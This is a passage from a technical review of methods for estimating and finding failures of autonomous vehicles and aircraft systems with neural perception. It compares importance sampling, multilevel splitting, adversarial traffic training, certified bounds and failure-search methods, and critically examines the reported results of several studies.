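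Darkness is one such cause. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a separate error table for each. TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre and pointing straight, TaxiNet gave 964 correct readings in bright images and 44 that put it in the centre but pointing left. In dark images, it gave 499 and 621.

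They then calculated the probability of leaving the centreline too far behind over 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts in the centre and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Lighting | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

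The last row uses a single table for all images, as if the light could change independently from one step to the next. The result is surprisingly close to the average over all trips if the light stayed the same throughout each one, which would be about 33%, since the accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images were bright. Assuming independence changes the result little here because perception errors are common and a few are enough to cause a failure. For 20 consecutive misses at a 1% miss rate, the same assumption was off by tens of orders of magnitude.

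Trips in the dark are 18 times as dangerous as trips in bright light, a difference that the average does not show. An operator who knew this could use the system only in bright light, at least until a retrained network did better.

Watson and colleagues can bound the risk even if nobody knows how the light will change. Suppose that every stretch of 20 steps, bright or dark, has a failure probability of at most ε from any permitted starting distribution, and that the distribution of the aircraft that survive it is also permitted. The probability of a failure in k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, regardless of the order of bright and dark stretches.

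We can include a persistent cause in this way only if we know what it is and have images for it. The table therefore omits hidden causes, like the unusual objects discussed after the Tempe crash. Another option is to include in the state whether the last reading was wrong. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* does something similar for adaptive cruise control, using a Markov chain that lets missed detections persist. It bounds the average squared deviation from the desired motion, not the probability of failure.

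Every addition makes the model larger. The TaxiNet model has 15 combinations of position and heading, but ten variables with ten levels each would give ten billion combinations, and the tester would need representative images of each. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the mix of images will be the same in operation as in the data, and they describe their result as an average-case analysis rather than a worst-case one.

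### Road hazards at intersections

A road model can stay small if it leaves out individual frames. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, describe driving with eight main states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between two, whether it is above or below 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. They took the transition rates between these states from recordings of human drivers. Each braking state can lead to an accident, and a numerical solver calculates the probability that one has happened by a given time.

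Popov and colleagues represent perception by the probability of overlooking a hazard when it first appears. They set this probability at 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per hazard, not per frame, and consider both values very optimistic. Their model also assumes that misses persist. In fast driving between intersections, an overlooked hazard stays overlooked for 0.8 seconds on average, which is eight misses in a row at ten frames a second.

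With a probability of 10⁻³, the car has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours and a 0.12% chance of a minor one. With 10⁻⁴, both chances are about ten times lower. When perception is perfect but the driving policy, which decides how to respond, fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of a serious accident is 1.2%. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends mainly on the driving policy.

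That conclusion depends heavily on what happens after a hazard is overlooked. In the recordings, cars driving fast between intersections began braking for a hazard, without slowing below 15 m/s, about 170 times per hour. Even at a tenth of that rate, the car would meet about 155,000 hazards in 9,100 hours and overlook 155 of them. A 0.1% chance of a serious accident is possible only if nearly all the overlooked hazards end harmlessly. The perception experiment assumes that the car eventually detects every hazard and that no accident happens before it does, so it excludes cases like the stopped car that the tracker loses for too long. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the rates at which hazards turn into accidents may be impossible to measure accurately, and they vary these rates to see how much the results change.

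### Training a detector on the errors that matter

The same kind of calculation can help improve a perception system. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, May 2022) applied it to a camera system that detects other aircraft so that a controller can climb or descend to avoid them. The researchers calculated the expected future loss in each state if the system misses the other aircraft, and compared it with the expected loss if the system detects it. The difference is small when the aircraft are far apart or a collision has become unavoidable, and largest when there is just enough time left to escape.

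They used this risk function to generate more training images of the situations where a miss matters most, and to add a penalty for risky errors to the detector's training objective. The baseline detector was trained on 10,000 simulated images with the other aircraft placed evenly across the camera's view.

Corso and colleagues tested the detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision without evasive action. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically at the same time. Choosing the training images by risk reduced near collisions by 33%, and adding the penalty brought the reduction to 37%. In one encounter that only the redesigned system resolved, it detected the other aircraft earlier and in more frames.

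The 37% is a relative reduction measured in encounters designed to be dangerous, so it does not give a collision probability for ordinary flight. The risk calculation also assumes that the chance of a miss depends only on the current state. Corso and colleagues note that this assumption limits the method's use with perception systems that combine information from several frames, such as trackers.

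## Estimating crash rates in simulated highway traffic

A complete driving system in traffic has too many states for the direct calculation used for the taxiing aircraft, so testers return to sampling. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used adaptive importance sampling to test such a system on a simulated highway in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). Engineers had already used the approach for aircraft collision avoidance, as Katz, Moss and colleagues describe in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

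### A full driving system among five other cars

The simulation reproduces about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. The car under test shares the road with five others. Each run begins with random positions, headings and speeds between 10 and 20 m/s. A neural network trained on recordings of human drivers on the same highway controls the other five cars. The researchers randomly vary 404 parameters in that network so the drivers behave differently from run to run.

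One version of the simulated car relied mainly on lidar, and the other used a network that turns rendered camera images and lidar readings directly into driving commands. The simulation did not draw perception errors at random for either version. If the network misjudges another car from a certain angle, it may keep misjudging it for many frames, as it would on a road. The test therefore needs no assumption about whether errors in successive frames are independent, but it does need rendered images that cause the same errors as real ones.

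O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the rate of dangerous events, which is not the same as the crash rate. They recorded the smallest *time to collision* in each run, meaning the time until two vehicles would collide if they kept moving as they were, and counted a run as dangerous if this fell below a threshold of 0.14 to 0.25 seconds. Because they measured from the centre of the test car and stopped the run on contact, some crashes don't count. For example, if the car's front bumper is 2.4 metres from its centre and it runs into the back of another car at a relative speed of 5 m/s, the time to collision on contact is still about 0.5 seconds. Sideswipes reach lower values, and O'Kelly and colleagues note that they were common among the dangerous events.

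| System and threshold | Plain Monte Carlo | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | (1.2 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵ | (2.0 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lidar, 0.19 s | (1.33 ± 0.03) × 10⁻³ | (1.08 ± 0.10) × 10⁻³ |
| Camera, 0.22 s | (1.1 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴ | (0.6 ± 0.2) × 10⁻⁴ |
| Camera, 0.24 s | (4.3 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁴ | (1.9 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁴ |

(The ± figures are standard errors. For the lidar system, plain Monte Carlo used 1.3 million runs and importance sampling 100,000. For the camera system, each used 50,000.)

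### What the speed-up leaves out

Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo. The learned proposal boxed the test car in and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. Because the simulator also ran faster than real time, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the total speed-up over road testing at 10 to 300 times per processor.

These figures leave out the runs needed to learn the proposal. For the lidar system, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, five times as many as the final estimate. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ at the strictest threshold, half that of importance sampling. The camera system needed only 20,000 runs for learning, so the method did save work there, which matters because each camera run took about 15 times as long.

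The gain was modest partly because O'Kelly and colleagues restricted how far the proposal distribution could differ from ordinary traffic. Each run used more than 400 random numbers, so a larger difference would have made the importance weights numerically unstable.

More worryingly, importance sampling gave a lower estimate than the plain runs for the camera system at all four thresholds tested. At 0.24 seconds, its estimate was less than half the plain one, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. O'Kelly and colleagues consider the importance-sampling estimates better calibrated, but the same pattern would appear if the proposal distribution rarely produced some kinds of dangerous event. The plain runs contained only about 20 events at that threshold, too few to tell which explanation is right.

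### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* avoids learning a proposal. It needs a score that shows how close a run has come to failure, such as the smallest distance so far, and a series of thresholds between ordinary driving and a crash. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version with fixed thresholds:

1. Start a batch of runs under ordinary conditions. Whenever a run reaches the first threshold, save the complete state of the simulation at that moment.
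2. Record the fraction of runs that reached it.
3. Pick saved states at random, using some of them several times, until the batch is full again. Continue each copy with fresh random numbers until it reaches the next threshold or ends.
4. Repeat up to the last threshold, which is the failure itself, and multiply the recorded fractions.

The multiplication works because a run must pass every threshold on its way to failure:

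P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level before it).

Suppose there are nine levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, and 1,000 runs at each level. The product of the probabilities is 10⁻⁹. About 100 runs succeed at each level, and the squared relative error per level is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. If the levels are independent, these squared errors add up to about 0.081, which gives a relative error of about 28%. This takes 9,000 runs, most of which start partway through. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ runs for the same precision. At 30 seconds a run on one machine, that would take more than 11,000 years, compared with at most 75 hours for the 9,000 runs.

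The real error is usually larger. The 100 runs that pass a level become 1,000 copies, so about ten copies share each history. After several levels, most of the batch may descend from a handful of the original runs, so it contains less information than 1,000 independent runs would.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that results also depend on the score and the thresholds. If a car looks safe until half a second before it crashes, the saved states come too late for fresh random numbers to change much. The paper distinguishes Fixed Effort, which refills the batch at every level as above, from RESTART, which merges split runs when they fall back below a level.

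### Failures that build up, and failures fixed at the start

Splitting suits failures that need many errors, because each copy keeps the errors its parent has accumulated. In the braking experiment, a crash seems to have taken about ten misses at a miss rate of around 2%. The probability of ten particular misses is about 10⁻¹⁷. If the score rises with every miss and each miss counts as one level, about 20 runs in each batch of 1,000 reach the next level. Ten levels take 10,000 runs and, in the ideal case, give a relative error of roughly 70%.

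Importance sampling would have to make all ten misses likely at the right moments and then correct for that by weighting each run by a product of up to 100 factors. Splitting draws every frame from the original error model, so it needs no such correction. The tester doesn't need to know the probability of each error, only how to restart the simulator from a saved state with new random numbers. The saved state must be complete, including the tracker's memory of earlier frames as well as the positions of the cars.

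Copying a run cannot introduce a cause that the simulator draws only once, at the start. In the hidden-cause example from the discussion of the Tempe crash, 0.1% of encounters involved an object that the detector missed in 90% of frames. A first batch of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of including no such object. In that case, every later copy inherits an ordinary object, and splitting would produce an estimate near 10⁻⁴¹, when the true probability is 10⁻⁴. The simplest remedy is to test the difficult objects separately and weight the result by how common they are.

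*Subset simulation*, a close relative of splitting, can change the starting conditions too. It makes small random changes to the inputs of the most dangerous runs and keeps the new runs that meet the current danger threshold. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for automated driving, practitioners said they already used similar techniques and named the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

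### Four traffic rules and a lane change

Innes and Ramamoorthy used splitting in a May 2024 study in which their earlier importance-sampling method failed badly. Their test car drives at 20 m/s in the middle lane of a highway, with a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead. It has to change lanes, but a slow car cuts into the overtaking lane after 0.6 seconds, and another car merges from the right after one second. Each run lasts four seconds, or 40 steps.

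The perception error model imitates a PointPillars lidar detector. One part predicts whether the detector misses an obstacle, and another predicts the error in the obstacle's position. Both were fitted to 65,500 entries from nuScenes. The model's inputs do not include earlier misses. Unlike the car in the braking test, the car in the highway simulation has a tracker, which also predicts whether each vehicle will change lanes.

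Innes and Ramamoorthy wrote four traffic rules in Signal Temporal Logic and used each rule's safety margin as the score. Splitting needs this margin at every step of every partial run. Computing it would normally mean re-evaluating the whole run each time, so they used an *online monitor*, which stores intermediate results and updates them at each step. For a rule about the smallest distance, for example, the monitor compares the new distance with the smallest so far.

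The method also set its own thresholds. It started with 250 runs and at each stage discarded the 25 safest. It replaced each with a copy of a surviving run, restarted from the moment that run first passed the new threshold. Each stage therefore multiplied the estimate by 0.9.

| Rule | Reference, 100,000 plain runs | Splitting, with reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | (8.8 ± 6.2) × 10⁻³ |
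| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | (1.5 ± 2.1) × 10⁻³ |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | (4.7 ± 3.4) × 10⁻³ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | (3.5 ± 18) × 10⁻⁴ |

For the first three rules, the average estimate was within about 30% of the reference value. Learned importance sampling gave 7.6 × 10⁻²² for unnecessary braking, which is too low by more than 18 orders of magnitude. For the rarest violation, the splitting estimate was about seven times too high, and its spread was five times the estimate. The reference value is also uncertain here because it is based on about five violations.

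Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that splitting gives better estimates than plain Monte Carlo in fewer simulations. However, their plain comparison used only 250 runs and found no violations of the last three rules. Splitting added more than 1,100 partial runs to its original 250, because reaching a probability of 9.1 × 10⁻³ in steps of 0.9 takes about 45 stages. The same number of complete plain runs would have given a relative error of about 28% for the safe-distance rule, compared with a reported spread of 70% for splitting. Partial runs take less computation, and Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the changing number of simulations makes such comparisons difficult. Still, splitting has little chance to show an advantage when violations are this common, because the computation it needs grows with the number of levels, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs ten times as much each time the failure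 becomes ten times rarer.

The method was sensitive to the number of runs discarded per stage. For the rarest rule, discarding too few or too many often led to an "extinction", in which all runs had the same margin, leaving no basis for choosing which ones to copy.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

The 2018 highway study and the lane-change study both left the other cars' behaviour unchanged once a run had started. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to make adversarial manoeuvres at critical moments in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023).

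Every tenth of a second, each vehicle near the test car can change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. The normal probability of each choice comes from recordings of real traffic. A danger measure identifies the vehicle that could most easily cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The other vehicles keep driving normally. Each run is weighted, as in any importance sampling, but only the moments when the network intervenes can affect the weight. This keeps the weights manageable on long drives, where multiplying thousands of varying factors would make them useless.

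Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, made no progress in a preliminary test. Feng and colleagues removed the steps at which no crash was near, more than 99% of the total in that test, and trained on the rest.

The basic experiment used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. In 234 million runs without trained traffic, the test car crashed about 37 times, a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run. With trained traffic, it crashed in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times as often.

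Feng and colleagues measured the speed-up by comparing the number of runs needed for a confidence interval that extends 30% to either side of the estimate. Plain testing took 190 million runs and the trained traffic took an average of 91,000, so the trained traffic was about 2,100 times faster. This speed-up is a tenth of the increase in crashes, because crashes with unequal weights contain less information than the same number of ordinary ones. The 91,000 runs exclude those used to train the traffic. The speed-up was about 940 times on 25-kilometre drives and about 2,400 times at a simulated German roundabout.

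Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks. The car drove on empty roads while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The crash-rate estimate reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. They compare this with 25 million and 21 million drives in ordinary traffic, a speed-up of more than 100,000.

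Nobody could carry out 25 million track drives, so a figure like this is calculated from the estimated crash rate, given that plain testing needs about 30 crashes for this precision. If the trained traffic failed to produce one type of crash, the estimated rate would be too low. Plain testing would then seem to need more drives, and the speed-up would look larger.

The simulations offer a better check, because Feng and colleagues compared types of crash and impact speeds as well as the total rate. The weighted results agreed with plain testing within the precision of the data. This comparison could reveal a missing type of crash if it were common, but a type that made up 5% of crashes would have appeared only about twice among the 37 crashes in plain testing.

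When the simulated traffic was trained only on its own latest behaviour, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this underestimate by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

The experiments varied the traffic and the road layout, but not the weather or the car's perception errors. They measure how well the car handles other drivers, but provide little evidence about long series of missed frames.

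### How a missed failure hides itself

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* uses a single random number to prove that a proposal can miss one way of failing and still look precise.

Suppose the sideways disturbance to a car follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and the car crashes if the disturbance exceeds 4 standard deviations to the right or 3 to the left. The true crash probability is then 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.35 × 10⁻³, or about 1.4 × 10⁻³, nearly all of it from disturbances to the left.

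A tester who knows only about crashes to the right moves the centre of the distribution to +4. About half of the runs then end in a crash, and 10,000 runs give an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a reported error of about 2%. The estimate is 44 times too low. A disturbance of more than 3 to the left is more than 7 standard deviations from the new centre, and the chance that any of the 10,000 runs contains one is about one in 80 million. Such a run would have a weight of roughly half a billion or more.

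*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* also reports an experiment with two kinds of failure and probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a simple proposal found only one of the two kinds. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low, so avoiding a learned proposal does not prevent underestimation. If the first runs to pass a threshold all head for the same kind of failure, their copies do too.

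The cross-entropy method worked well when its proposal could have two separate centres. This suggests finding the most likely example of each way of failing, called a *dominating point*, and building a proposal around all of them. Search methods such as those in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* can supply candidates, although they do not estimate how often each failure occurs. The difficulty is knowing when all the dominating points have been found.

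### Upper bounds with a guarantee

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* is designed to give an upper bound on the probability of failure without finding the exact set of failures. The tester first trains a neural network on simulated runs to predict which conditions lead to failure, then enlarges the predicted failure region until it includes every condition that the safe runs have not ruled out. The tester then estimates the probability of this larger region by importance sampling, using a proposal built from the region's dominating points.

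One safe run can rule out failures under all milder conditions only if failures are *orthogonally monotone*. This means that if certain conditions cause a failure, making any of them more extreme still causes one. For example, if the car behind hits a braking car, it must also hit one that brakes harder. The method also requires normally distributed random inputs.

The researchers tried the method on a car following a human driver whose acceleration changes at random every four seconds for a minute. Testing whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, with an error of around 1%, took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds. They estimate that plain Monte Carlo would have taken 3.7 months. The monotonicity assumption is plausible here because the outcome depends almost entirely on how hard the driver ahead brakes, although they describe the scenario only as close to monotone. *Certifiable Deep Importance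 Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) adds a matching lower bound, which gives the tester an interval for the crash rate.

In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues applied these ideas to perception. They took traffic-sign images that a classifier had recognised correctly, added random noise to every pixel and estimated how often the classifier then got the sign wrong. With moderate noise, this happened about twice in a million images.

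| Method | Images for a 10% relative error | Estimate compared with the plain one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 18.2 million | – |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 419,000 | 2% higher |
| Certified upper bound | 118,000 | 14 times as high |

(By the 100/p rule, plain Monte Carlo would need about 50 million images, so the savings may be larger than reported.)

Deep Importance Sampling uses the learned failure region without enlarging it. This brings the estimate much closer to the true value but loses most of the guarantee. In a second test, with more noise, the estimate was 9% too low. A developer comparing two classifiers would still prefer this method, because an upper bound that is 14 times too high may rank them in the wrong order. The upper bound is more useful for showing that a classifier is safe enough.

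Even the upper bound had weaker support here than in theory. Each image has 1,024 pixels, and the failure region had far more dominating points than the first 100, which Arief and colleagues used and which took 72 hours to find. It is also doubtful whether misread signs are monotone, since a little more noise in one pixel could make the classifier read the sign correctly again. They tested single images, so the results do not show how often a classifier misreads the same sign in 20 successive frames.

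### A guarantee without assumptions about the failures

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (April 2026) replaces the assumption about the shape of the failure region with a limit on the weights. It uses a *defensive mixture*, which draws a share α of the runs from a proposal that targets failures and the rest from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If half the runs are ordinary, the largest possible weight is 2.

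With weights limited in this way, the paper proves an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for any number of runs, N, with confidence 1 − β:

average weighted failure + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the measured variance of the weighted results. The guarantee requires independent runs and known probabilities under both distributions. A poor proposal makes the bound looser but not wrong.

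In a test with a simulated quadrotor, the true failure probability was about 0.0137. After a million runs, the new bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for a standard bound from plain Monte Carlo. The new bound is tighter because its second term shrinks when the proposal fits the failures well.

For very rare failures, the third term dominates. At 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/N, even if no run fails. To show that a failure probability is at most 10⁻⁹, a tester would need at least 8.6 billion runs, nearly three times as many as the 3/n rule requires. If half the runs were drawn from ordinary conditions, the minimum would be 17 billion.

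This is because only the ordinary runs can reveal a way of failing that the targeted proposal misses, and they are no better at this than plain Monte Carlo. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the failures must hold even if there is one that the proposal never produces. Getting below this limit requires knowing more about the failures, for example that they are monotone or that a list of all the ways to fail is proven complete.

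### Choosing a method

| Method | Number of runs | Access to the simulator | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 3/p to bound p, 100/p to estimate it within 10% | Start a run and observe the outcome | Sees no failures |
| Adaptive importance sampling | 100,000 for p ≈ 10⁻⁵, plus 500,000 for learning, in the lidar test | Control the random inputs and know their probabilities | Far too low if the proposal misses a way of failing |
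| Multilevel splitting | 9,000 for p = 10⁻⁹ in the ideal case | Save and restart runs midway, with a score for progress towards failure | Wide spread; misses rare causes fixed at the start |
| Trained traffic | 91,000 for p ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, plus training | Control nearby vehicles at every step and know the probability of each manoeuvre | Too low if training narrows to a few kinds of crash |
| Certified upper bound | 118,000 for p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶, plus learning the failure region | Know that inputs are normally distributed and failures monotone | Too high, by a factor of 14 in the traffic-sign test |
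| Bound with limited weights | At least 8.6/p to show that the probability is at most p | Control the random inputs and know their probabilities | Too high for very rare failures |

The run counts come from different problems and levels of precision, so they show what each method has achieved rather than which is fastest.

A tester can check any of the faster methods by relaxing the definition of failure and comparing the method's estimate with one from plain Monte Carlo. If crashes have a probability of 10⁻⁹, coming within two metres of another car may have a probability of 10⁻⁴, which plain Monte Carlo can estimate to within 10% in a million runs. If the faster method gives a much lower figure for these near misses, it is missing some of them, and its crash estimate is probably also too low. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence that the crash estimate is right, because some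 crashes develop without the near misses that the relaxed test counts.

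## Searching for collisions in a commercial truck's software

To repair a fault, engineers need an example of it more than they need its probability. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues reported a search for such examples in an autonomous truck's software, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. Torc Robotics, which develops the truck and plans to start commercial long-haul driving in 2027, helped fund the study and employs three of its authors.

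### A car cuts in

In the test scenario, a car merges into the truck's lane on a highway. At every step, the simulator adds a random error to the truck's perceived position of the nearest vehicle. A run fails if the truck hits the car. The truck always detects the car, so the test covers position errors but not frames in which the car is missed.

The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation that grows with distance:

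- along the road: 0.02x + 1
- across the road: 0.00625y + 0.2

Here x and y are the distances to the car in each direction. If the units are metres, typical errors for a car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side are 2 metres along the road and about 0.2 metres across it.

These numbers are a specification rather than a measurement, because real sensor noise is expensive to measure and varies with the hardware. Warner and colleagues treat the distribution as an upper limit on the errors the perception system may make. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

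Torc's planner chooses among long-range paths by a hierarchy of rules, then refines the chosen path, and has separate safety overrides. For comparison, the researchers tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. The formula led to collisions in 40.1% of plain Monte Carlo runs, while Torc's planner had none.

### Two ways to search

*Adaptive stress testing* trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. At each step the adversary chooses the position error, and over many runs it learns which errors lead to a collision. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

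The adversary's score rewards it for finding likely failures. In the truck study, each error adds the logarithm of its probability density to the score, so more likely errors score higher. A run that ends without a collision also loses 5,000 points, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between the vehicles at their closest.

Suppose ordinary noise scores −1,500 over a run and the truck passes three metres from the car. The total is −1,500 − 5,000 − 3,000 = −9,500. If much less likely noise scores −2,900 but causes a collision, the total is −2,900, which is much higher. The adversary therefore learns to prioritise causing a collision over making the noise likelier.

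*Diffusion-based failure sampling* trains a generator of noise sequences instead. The generator is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which turns random numbers into realistic examples by removing noise in stages. In the truck study, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run 500 simulations with ordinary noise and record how close the truck came to the car in each.
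2. Keep the least safe 30% and train the generator on their noise sequences.
3. Simulate 500 new sequences from the generator, keep the least safe again and retrain.

This resembles the cross-entropy method from the braking experiment, but a diffusion model can represent several separate ways of failing. In one scenario from *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the cross-entropy method produced too few examples of two groups of failures and too many of a rare third group. The diffusion model captured complex sets of failures better.

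### What the searches found

| | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Time for the test runs | 26.2 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Test runs with a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% (nine runs) |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

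The costs cover only the test runs, at $1.20 an hour for a cloud computer with a graphics processor. With the training runs and their collisions included, stress testing cost about 1.5 cents per collision and diffusion sampling about 61 cents. Plain Monte Carlo cost $31 and found no collisions.

By the 3/n rule, 2,000 runs without a collision show only that the failure probability is at most about 0.15% under this noise model. A truck that met one such cut-in an hour could still average one collision every 670 hours. A tighter limit was affordable. A plain run took about 47 seconds, so the 30,000 failure-free runs needed for a limit of 10⁻⁴ would cost about $470, and the three million needed for 10⁻⁶ about $47,000. Those runs would support a much stronger claim about this one scenario, but they might not produce any collisions for the engineers to study.

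Diffusion sampling and the adversary found very different collisions. Their average log-probabilities differ by about 1,380, a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability density. The comparison is rough because each log-probability is summed only up to the collision, and the runs may differ in length. Warner and colleagues describe the noise from diffusion sampling as about as likely as that in plain Monte Carlo runs. They also found that diffusion sampling produced more varied failures, while the adversary tended to repeat one pattern.

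A gap this large can arise without an implausible error at any single step. In one dimension, an error of two standard deviations has a density about 4.5 times lower than an error of one. If the adversary chooses the larger error at each of 500 steps, these factors multiply to about 10³²⁶.

### Why neither percentage is a crash rate

The 94.6% measures how well the adversary learned to cause collisions. Across different training settings, the share of runs with a collision ranged from 3% to 100% with the same planner and scenario. Setting the learning rate too high or too low was enough to reduce it from 96% to 3%.

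Diffusion sampling's 3.1% could more easily be mistaken for a crash rate, but it is about 20 times the highest rate compatible with the plain runs. This figure, too, depends on how much the generator is trained. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) used 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem, compared with 1,000 for the truck, where the simulator limited the total running time. With more training, the generator would probably cause collisions much more often without any change in the truck's safety.

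One test problem was a simulated lunar lander with noisy readings of its position and tilt. Its probability of missing the landing pad was 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, estimated from two billion ordinary runs. After training, diffusion sampling missed the pad in 67% of runs and adaptive stress testing in 91%, both more than a million times the rate in ordinary runs. However, adaptive stress testing represented the failures less well, as its examples came close to only 3% of a sample of real failures, compared with 88% for diffusion sampling.

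Aircraft tests show a similar gap. Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In almost six million random encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had about one near mid-air collision per 5,700 encounters.

Estimating the probability of failure from the failures the search found would require importance weights, which depend on each noise sequence's likelihood under both the original noise model and the search's distribution. The truck study reports only the likelihood under the original model, so despite its title, it does not estimate how often failures occur.

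The probability of the most likely failure can be much lower than the total probability of failure. Suppose a car crashes if its detector misses exactly ten of 100 frames, and the detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each frame. Each sequence with ten misses has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²¹. But there are 17 trillion such sequences, so the probability of a crash is 7 × 10⁻⁸, more than 13 orders of magnitude higher.

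Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with a simulated car in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They first adjusted the car's software until it had no collisions in 100 random runs of each scenario, using a perception error model of the BEVFusion detector. A search then found errors that caused a collision in all five scenarios. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection and position errors averaging six centimetres were enough. Such errors were quite likely under the perception error model, yet none had caused a collision in the random runs. A failure probability of up to 3% is still compatible with 100 clean runs. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that the real risk depends on the total probability of all errors that cause a failure, which they could not calculate.

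### From a collision to a diagnosis

Engineers can replay a collision found in simulation to see what went wrong. Warner and colleagues sorted the nine collisions from diffusion sampling by how hard the truck would have had to brake. Four would have required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², which is more than the truck can manage, so they classed these as unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner. Ten other runs were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

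The braking threshold is a crude way to assign blame. When a truck closes in on a car directly ahead, the required deceleration rises steeply just before impact, even if gentle braking would have been enough a few seconds earlier. On average, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact, but the required deceleration passed 7 m/s² only 0.23 seconds before impact. Some "unavoidable" collisions may therefore have begun because the planner responded too late. Nine collisions are also too few to estimate the split precisely. Five were attributed to the planner, but its true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%.

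The researchers looked for recurring patterns in 300 collisions from stress testing using principal component analysis, which looks for a few basic shapes that together reproduce most of the variation in a dataset. They grouped the results into three typical noise sequences, which they call "eigenfailures". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The trained adversary was just as effective when the car cut in five metres nearer or farther away, causing a collision in all 200 runs.

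The sideways errors were similar in all the collisions, while the errors along the road varied. The researchers conclude that errors along the road matter more. The opposite is also possible, because if a collision requires a particular sideways error, the adversary will repeat that error while the error along the road varies. Their observation that a cut-in collision required a leftward error fits this explanation. Adding each type of error separately would show which matters more.

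The patterns also include errors that did nothing to cause the collision. For example, the adversary often added a rightward error before the leftward one. An engineer who took the whole sequence as a description of a sensor fault would look for a fault that doesn't exist.

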